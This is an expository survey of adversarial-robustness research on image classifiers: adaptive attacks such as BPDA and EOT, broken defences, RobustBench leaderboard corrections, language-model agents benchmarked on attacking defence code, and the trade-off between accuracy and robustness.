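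Two groups of defenders qualified their claims in private correspondence. One, which had designed a statistic for detecting adversarial examples, said it had never meant the statistic as a defence. The other, whose method rebuilds each image from patches of clean ones, said the method might do better against an attacker who did not know the exact patching process. That may be true, but it's a weaker claim than white-box robustness.

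### A differentiable stand-in for a step that blocks gradients

Software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image by working backwards through the network and multiplying the derivatives of all the steps. If one step has a derivative of zero, the whole product is zero. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which avoids this problem. The attacker runs the defence forwards unchanged, but on the backward pass replaces that step with a smooth function that approximates it.

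The simplest case is a classifier f behind a preprocessing step g that leaves the image nearly unchanged, so that g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of g is then close to that of the identity function, which is 1, and at a point x̂ the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

Suppose that g rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. Pixels at 100 and 101 both become 96, so the true derivative is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. With BPDA, the attacker computes how the loss would change if the classifier received a value slightly above 96. If the loss would rise, the attacker raises the pixel by 2 at each step, to 102, 104 and 106. At 106 the rounded value is 112. The attacker has moved the pixel by 6, but the classifier's input has changed by 16, so in this case the rounding has helped the attacker.

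Each of these gradients is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The substitution must also be made only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the awkward step on both passes, the attack became far less effective or failed, presumably because it was then optimising against a different model.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that BPDA defeated, turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone, and 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues replaced each on–off step with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had reduced robustness. The designers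 had trained the network against a weak attack, and it never learned to resist a strong one. An early warning sign in their own results was that adversarial examples made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

### Averaging over a defence's randomness

If a defence applies a random transformation t to the image before classifying it, the gradient from a single run may point in a poor direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had developed a year earlier, attacks the average output instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k separate runs:

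$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each colour value. Suppose the true slope for one value is 0.2 and the defence's randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 10 runs raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 runs raises it to 98%. PGD takes many steps, so it can make progress even when many of the signs are wrong.

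Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off some of the network's units. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. An EOT attack that averaged gradients over ten runs per step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Another defence randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and padded it with a random border. Its designers' best attack averaged over a small fixed set of patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed averaging over more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues did so, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

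EOT and BPDA can also be combined. A defence that drops random pixels and then fills them in is both random and non-differentiable, and an attack using EOT, with BPDA inside each run, broke it.

### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

These results changed how people tested defences. In 2017 almost no defence paper included an adaptive attack, in 2018 about a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the newer evaluations were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences and defeated them all, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. They had picked the defences to cover a variety of ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail in general. It is still hard to dismiss, because peer reviewers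 had accepted all thirteen papers and the designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked. The remaining group did not answer the first message.

k-winners-take-all was one of the thirteen, and its designers had set out to mask gradients on purpose. An ordinary network passes the output of each layer through a simple function that sets negative values to zero. This defence keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

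$$\phi_k(\mathbf y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } \mathbf y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When k is 2, a layer with the outputs 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 passes 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0 to the next layer. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0 instead. The gradient describes how the outputs currently kept would change, but not this switch. Such switches happen constantly in a deep network, so the loss becomes a series of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction and found several jumps within a change of 0.1% to the input.

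The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained network with this function. Their gradient-based attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps. They also tested the network on adversarial examples made for an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree. They argue that two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally, and that adversarial examples made for one typically fool the other less than half the time.

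Their own attack estimated the average slope of the loss around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, in opposite pairs, at each of 100 steps. In effect it climbed the averaged loss

$$\bar L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(x+\delta)\big],\qquad \sigma=8/255,$$

which is smooth even where L itself jumps. This is the same idea as EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves with an ordinary activation function.

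### A detector that watched for the wrong thing

*The Odds are Odd*, a defence from 2019, leaves the classifier alone and tries to detect adversarial examples from how they react to noise. Let m_i(x) be the lead of the predicted class over class i, that is, the difference between their scores. The detector adds random noise δ many times and computes how much the lead shrinks on average:

$$m_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[m_i(x+\delta)\big].$$

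The defence rejects an image if the shrinkage is above a threshold for any class. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

Existing attacks trip this detector in different ways. PGD pushes the loss as high as it can, which produces a wrong answer with an abnormally large lead, and noise cuts the lead sharply. Attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation stop just across the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to bring back the correct answer. Some invented figures illustrate this:

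| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 20.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Smallest perturbation | 0.5 | −4.0 | 4.5 |
| Imitation of an unaltered image | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the attack that Tramèr and colleagues used. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and searched for an allowed perturbation that gave the attacked image x′ nearly the same scores, by minimising

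$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2,$$

where z is the list of scores. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they also averaged the objective over random noise, it caught none, which was fewer than its rate of false alarms on ordinary images.

The detector's designers had already tried combining EOT with PGD. That attack failed because it still maximised the loss, which pushed the top class's score suspiciously far above the rest. The problem was the attack's objective rather than its gradients, the reverse of k-winners-take-all. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that their imitation attack, which copies another image's scores, would work if the detector sat on top of an adversarially trained classifier, since such classifiers make those scores hard to copy.

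Other defences among the thirteen failed for reasons that a standard checklist would not include. One applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs, which leaves them mathematically unchanged but makes the gradients numerically unstable, and the defence failed once the attackers removed this step. Another, a complicated generative classifier, was so random that it misclassified 5% to 10% of ordinary images on any given try. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

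Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and spent most of their effort reading each defence's code, guessing which component mattered, and building the simplest attack that targeted it.

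### Corrections on the leaderboard

AutoAttack clearly overestimates robust accuracy for a few models on RobustBench. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks, only four of the 99 entries have a best known robust accuracy more than half a percentage point below the AutoAttack result. All four add an unusual component to the network.

| Entry | Network it builds on | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack behind the correction |
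|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack, plus APGD examples from the network it builds on |
| k-winners-take-all, DenseNet-121 | not listed | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD, plus 30 restarts of Square Attack |

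In each of the three rows with a figure for the underlying network, the defence first appeared to improve on that network but scored below it after the correction.

MeanSparse is an addition to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from the idea that small variations of an internal feature around its average carry little information about the picture but give an attacker room to work in. They measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel (a group of related features) on the training images. Then they insert the following step before every activation function:

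$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With μ = 2.0, σ = 0.8 and α = 0.25, the step sets every feature from 1.8 to 2.2 to 2.0, so 2.15 becomes 2.0 and 2.3 is unchanged. The step requires no retraining and barely lowers clean accuracy, which went from 93.68% to 93.63% on the largest network.

The derivative is zero inside the flat band. Features outside the band still pass gradients back, so AutoAttack receives a gradient that looks normal but leaves out part of the network. The missing part matters because the step's output jumps at each edge of the band. If an attacker pushes a feature from 2.19 to 2.21, the output goes from 2.0 to 2.21, but the derivative at 2.19 is zero. BPDA restores the missing derivatives.

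Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, but they defend it with two results. First, it also helped against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, raising a small ResNet-18 network's accuracy under that attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. Second, they tested it against an adaptive attack, a version of PGD with a penalty for changing any feature inside MeanSparse's flat band. This attack lowered accuracy only slightly, from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% of the same network without MeanSparse.

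Neither reply is strong. Square Attack is much weaker than APGD on these networks (the unmodified ResNet-18 keeps 57.37% accuracy under Square Attack and 49.12% under APGD), so it is poorly suited to finding a weakness of two or three points. The penalty discourages the attack from changing the flattened features, although pushing them over the edge of the band is one of the best ways to hurt the network, and it does not restore the missing gradients. The later attack with BPDA was a more direct test. The corrected figure is 2.13 points below that of the original on the smaller network and 0.61 points below on the larger one, where the difference is small and could be mostly chance.

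The stable neural ODE defence adds an ODE block to an adversarially trained WideResNet. An ordinary network transforms its input in a fixed number of separate steps, whereas a neural ODE computes its output by solving a differential equation. The equation in this defence has Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points, so a solution that starts close enough to one stays close to it. This is intended to make a slightly perturbed image end up near the same place as the original. The attack behind the correction bypassed the block by generating adversarial examples with APGD on the underlying WideResNet, then testing them on the full model. Together with AutoAttack, this lowered robust accuracy by 7.08 points. An attacker with access to the whole model should not gain that much by ignoring part of it, so the gradients through the block were probably misleading.

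For k-winners-take-all, the correction came mostly from repeating the attack. A single run of Square Attack has a limited number of queries and may fail on a loss surface full of jumps, so the attack was restarted thirty times. The remaining 7.40% accuracy is for a different network from the one that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%. Their attack used 20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps, or about two million per image, compared with 5,000 queries in one standard run of Square Attack.

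The leaderboard marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all, but not for the two MeanSparse networks. Partial gradient masking added to an already robust network is harder to notice than a complete failure of the gradients.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and a bug in the attack

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. This roughly matched the best models of the time on CIFAR-10 and beat them by about five points on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%.

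The defence is partly inspired by the small involuntary movements of the human eye. It makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to each, and feeds the stack to one network. It then takes predictions from many of the network's layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, the earlier layers often still predict dog. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that one layer with a badly wrong prediction cannot override the others.

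Suppose that three layers give these scores to two classes:

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 0 | 20 |

A plain average gives 3 for dog and 7.7 for car, so the fooled layer makes car win. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from its row, which leaves (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining value in each column, which is zero for both classes. Finally, it takes a middle value for each class, here the second-highest of the three. Dog gets 0 and car gets −2, so dog wins.

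The same rule hinders attacks. Each class's final score comes from whichever layer is in the chosen position, and that layer changes as the image changes. The gradient therefore depends on only a few layers at a time, and the random noise makes it even less stable.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and got 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The 72% came from larger models that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released. Before building a new attack, Zhang and colleagues ran the planted-weakness test of Zimmermann and colleagues on the original evaluation. The evaluation found the planted example only 60% of the time. They then strengthened the attack in stages:

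| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more EOT samples and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result for each image from this attack and a version of APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

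The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while searching for the perturbation, then restoring it for the test. The attacks used only 100 test images, but the resulting sampling error of about three points is far smaller than the 50-point drop. All the attack techniques were at least two years old.

The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy close to zero because of a serious error in the attack code, which Fort found after failing to reproduce the result. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and that each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The perturbation reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could grow to 160/255, which obscured the image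 with noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and published the corrected figures above. They now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program, which would have caught the bug.

Fort maintains that the defence has real robustness. In a preliminary test with the correct bound, a stronger version that used all 54 layers of its network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the 13.6% for the weaker public version, and both figures are less than half of the original 48%.

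He also questions whether some successful attacks should count as failures of the classifier. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose the same wrong classes as the network, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If an allowed perturbation changes what a picture shows, the usual definition of robust accuracy wrongly counts the classifier's new answer as an error. But two pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence, and when Zhang and colleagues looked at their own adversarial examples, they could make sense of only some of the perturbations.

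One of the main reasons for taking the defence seriously had been that these perturbations looked recognisable, as they do for adversarially trained networks. ME-Net, an earlier defence and one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues defeated, had the same property and also turned out to have little robustness.

### Handing the attack to a language model

Good adaptive attacks take expert time, and few experts want to spend weeks on a defence they expect to fail. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do the work. An agent (a language model that can run code and read the results) receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within the bound. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unperturbed images.

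To collect defences, the team searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to about 10,000, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o cut them to 1,652. The team read these by hand and kept 211 that had public code and sufficiently different methods. After a few hours on each, they got the code for only 46 of the 211 to work, usually because of obsolete software libraries or missing instructions in the rest. The 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations, to which the team added 24 textbook-style defences, rewritten for a self-study course so that the code would be easy to follow. Most of the published defences in this collection were therefore impractical for outsiders to check.

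The benchmark's results come in two sets. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, report that the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the textbook-style defences and 37% of the real ones. The best single model they name, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, managed 79% and 30%. The earlier preprint has lower figures because it tested older models one at a time:

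| Attacker | Textbook-style defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (preprint) | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (preprint) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 (conference version) | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble (conference version) | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is a little uncertain because the preprint gives the underlying count as six of the 51 in one place and nine in another.

These percentages reflect the agents' abilities more than the defences' robustness. In the preprint, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a working version of the classifier for 31 of the 51 real implementations. It obtained gradients for only 22, so it never reached the attack stage on the other 29. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old release of the software library,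 because they kept calling functions that it does not have. A defence that an agent fails to break may therefore be robust or just badly documented. A successful attack is not always conclusive either, because the team sometimes had to run a simplified version of a defence or guess its settings.

Some of the 51 defences already had published attacks, which a model might have seen in training. This seems to have mattered little, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results. Attempts cost from about $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, so designers could run an agent against every new defence before publishing it. When Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automation, they had in mind fixed recipes rather than agents that read the code and adjust their attacks. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier,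 and newer ones can probably do better.

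## How far has robust accuracy risen since 2018, and what has it cost in clean accuracy?

On CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from 44.04% for a 2018 model to 73.71% for a 2024 model. The table shows the main steps, using the leaderboard's "best known" figures.

| Year | What was new | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
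| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES, a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy (ε = 0.031) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, retuned training | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
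| 2023 | Better image generators | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Revised network design | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network and dataset size | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) fell by a little more than half, from 55.96% for the 2018 model to 26.29% for the 2024 model. An attack turns about 50% of the 2018 model's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 21% for the 2024 model.

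Robust accuracy rose by 21.8 points up to October 2020, but by only 7.8 points in the four years after that. Robust error also fell more slowly in relative terms, by 39% in the early period and 23% in the later one, so having fewer errors left to remove explains only part of the slowdown. The table slightly overstates the early pace, because Mądry and colleagues had posted their preprint in 2017. Progress after 2020 was also uneven. The record rose by 0.7 points in 2021, did not change in 2022, then rose by 4.5 points in 2023 and 2.6 in 2024.

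Every record-setting model since the second 2019 entry was trained on extra images, real or synthetic. Among models trained without them, the best robust accuracy rose from 57.14% in 2020 to 58.09% in 2024.

Seven entries on the leaderboard, including TRADES, use ε = 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255, which limits the attacker to slightly smaller changes. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on adversarial training that uses less compute, offers a rough estimate of the effect. Its networks scored 76.14% under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 42.43% at 8/255, a fall of 5.6 points for each 1/255. At that rate, the smaller bound adds about half a point to robust accuracy. That is small compared with the nine points that separate TRADES from the 2018 model, but about as large as some later improvements, such as the 0.38 points between the two 2023 records,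 which could be chance.

### CIFAR-100 and the ℓ2 bound

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10. Entries in the RobustBench table range from 18.95% for a small network from 2020 (a PreActResNet-18) to 42.66% for a WideResNet-70-16 from 2023. This range exaggerates the progress because the networks differ so much in size. Another WideResNet-70-16, trained with extra real images, had already reached 36.88% in October 2020. Between the two WideResNets, robust accuracy rose by 5.8 points and clean accuracy rose from 69.15% to 75.22%. The corresponding pair on CIFAR-10 gained 4.8 points in robust accuracy.

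Under AutoAttack, the best CIFAR-100 model still misclassifies more than half of the test images. No later entry has beaten that model. MeanSparse appeared to, with 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack that restored its missing gradients lowered this to 42.25%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 20 models for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 bound of 0.5, with an average robust accuracy of 76.36%. The top model is another MeanSparse network, with 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is probably too high, because BPDA attacks lowered the robust accuracy of MeanSparse networks on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ leaderboards by 2.2 to 3.1 points.

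### Why has the CIFAR-10 record stood since 2024?

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table had no entry newer than 2024. It lists only models that somebody has submitted, so better ones may exist. Researchers have reported higher robust accuracy elsewhere, for example with MeanSparse and with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution defence. But later attacks reduced MeanSparse's robust accuracy to below the record, and removed most of the robustness of a smaller, public version of the multi-resolution defence.

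More recent papers often test much smaller networks than the record holders. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes an add-on for adversarially trained networks and tests it on a ResNet-18 and on a WideResNet-34-10, the size of the 2018 model. It reports that the add-on raises the ResNet-18's combined score over several attacks by 4.99 points. A rival add-on in the same comparison scores below 50% under AutoAttack on the larger network. Results at this scale are weak evidence of whether 73.71% is near a limit. An add-on that changes a network's activations also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, as MeanSparse did. The 42.43% from the 2025 paper is lower than the 2018 model's score, but that paper's method was designed to reduce the computation used in training.

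One possibility is that the field has run into a real ceiling. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for one. They are the team that trained the 73.71% model. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the main formula is

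$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where L is a loss that combines clean and adversarial performance, N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants chosen to fit the data. Larger networks and datasets shrink the terms with N and D towards zero, but E remains. When Bartoldson and colleagues converted this remaining loss into accuracy, they got a limit of about 90%.

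Approaching the limit would also take an enormous amount of computation. They estimate that matching human performance would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for the 73.71% model. An extrapolation across almost nine powers of ten could easily be far off, but it suggests that larger versions of the same method will not reach the limit.

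To find out why the limit was below 100%, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, would have reached 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognisable picture of the labelled class. They kept an image out of this group if at least two of the four raters (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The attack had turned a horse, say, into a fairly clear picture of something else. These images contradict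 the assumption behind the 8/255 bound that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. Fort had made a similar complaint from two pictures, and this is much better evidence.

The human score of 90.46% still has weaknesses. The three raters, all from the research team, were a small and unusual sample. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so some were hard to begin with. And the attack targeted the network, so the score does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the network's score rose to 79.49%. But they had looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score, and the figure is not comparable with the rest of the leaderboard.

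The compute required partly explains why the record stopped at 74%, which a ceiling near 90% would not. A training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, and the whole study used more than 10²² operations over hundreds of runs. Many university groups could not afford that, but a large company could. By the same paper's estimation method, training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model, took about 4 × 10²² operations. Compute alone therefore does not explain why nobody with a larger budget has pushed the record further.

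Fewer people also seem to be working on the problem. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard lists 18 entries from 2019, 25 from 2020, 23 from 2021, 17 from 2022, four from 2023 and ten from 2024. The decline began well before entries stopped, and the record rose by seven points during it. Some of the decline may reflect how actively the maintainers sought new entries, and we can't tell from the counts where the researchers went. The evidence for a hard limit on robust accuracy between 70% and 80% is weak, and the most likely explanation for the decline is that each further point had become expensive and few groups thought it worth the money.

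### The gap to ordinary classifiers

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, from 87.14% for the 2018 model to 93.68% for the 2024 model. Whether 93.68% is good depends on what a classifier without any defence can do, and papers on defences rarely give that figure. Bunzel collected it for all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards, and defined the gap as

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=a_{\text{robust}}-a_{\text{ordinary}},$$

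where each a is a clean accuracy. A negative gap means that the defended model is less accurate on unaltered images.

The result depends on which ordinary classifier supplies the second number. Bunzel used the best model, the median model and the median of the top ten from Papers with Code, a website that tracked published results. He computed each of these both with and without models that had used extra training data. He also used the best model available in the year of each defence, and an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. These are the average gaps for four of the comparisons, in percentage points:

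| Leaderboard | Models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

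The best ordinary models are 99.50% accurate on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. Comparing each defence with the best model of its own year hardly changes the gaps, since ordinary classifiers were already close to these figures by about 2020.

The averages include many old or weak defences. The ten most robust models on each leaderboard trail the best ordinary model in clean accuracy by an average of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞), 5.70 on CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

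The comparison by architecture comes closest to measuring how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, but it is also the least reliable. About half of the matches (94 of 184) are proxies, because nobody had published the accuracy of that exact network with ordinary training. For WideResNet-70-16, for instance, Bunzel uses the 95.34% that a WideResNet-40-8 scores on CIFAR-10. That is lower than the 96.0% he lists for the smaller WideResNet-28-10, so the proxy probably makes the drop in clean accuracy look too small.

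For CIFAR-100, Bunzel seems to have used a CIFAR-10 baseline by mistake. Bunzel puts the leading MeanSparse network, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That makes the baseline 95.34%, the same as the CIFAR-10 figure, but an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 17.47 points is therefore too large, and the 13.96 points from the ten exact matches is a better estimate.

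Two other faults in *VanillaBench* matter less. It ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so it puts MeanSparse first on every leaderboard despite the later corrections. Some of its chart captions also contradict its tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any defended CIFAR-10 model, but the tables show much higher accuracies. The figures above come from the tables.

Comparing an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one isolates the effect of adversarial training only if both had the same training data. Mądry and colleagues trained one network both ways on the same images, and its clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower with PGD training. The 2024 model is only 2.3 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but it also learned from 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network trained with those images might exceed the WideResNet's 96.0%. The loss of clean accuracy on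 CIFAR-10 has clearly shrunk, though by how much is uncertain.

Somebody choosing a classifier today would care more about the best available alternative. The 2024 model misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images and the best ordinary model 0.5%, so the defended model makes about twelve times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Suppose that a share q of all inputs are attacked, that the defended model gives up g points of clean accuracy, and that it keeps r% accuracy under attack while the ordinary model keeps none. The defended model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if

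$$q>\frac{g}{g+r}.$$

For the 2024 CIFAR-10 model, g is 5.8 and r is 73.7, so the threshold is about 7% of inputs. For the best CIFAR-100 model, it is about 33%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong because a mistake an attacker chooses may do far more damage than an ordinary one. Still, a service that is rarely attacked has an understandable reason to use an undefended classifier.

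### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that accuracy and robustness can conflict no matter how well a model is trained. Their argument uses an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and a large number d of weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is y times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

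The weak features are almost useless individually, but their average is very informative. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. This change is too small to flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

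No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. In 5% of unaltered cases the strong feature points to the wrong class, and a classifier with 99% accuracy has to side with the weak features in most of them. The attack can make an ordinary case look exactly like one of these, and the classifier then sides with the weak features again and is wrong. If p is the reliability of the strong feature, any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

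$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, this is 19%.

The proof depends on the attack making one class look like the other. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, cite later work arguing that standard image datasets allow both accuracy and robustness, and prove a version of this claim. Suppose no image lies within ε of two test images from different classes. Then every allowed perturbation of a test image has only one possible correct label, and a rule exists that always picks whichever of two given classifiers is right. Such a rule would match the clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier and the robust accuracy of a defended one.

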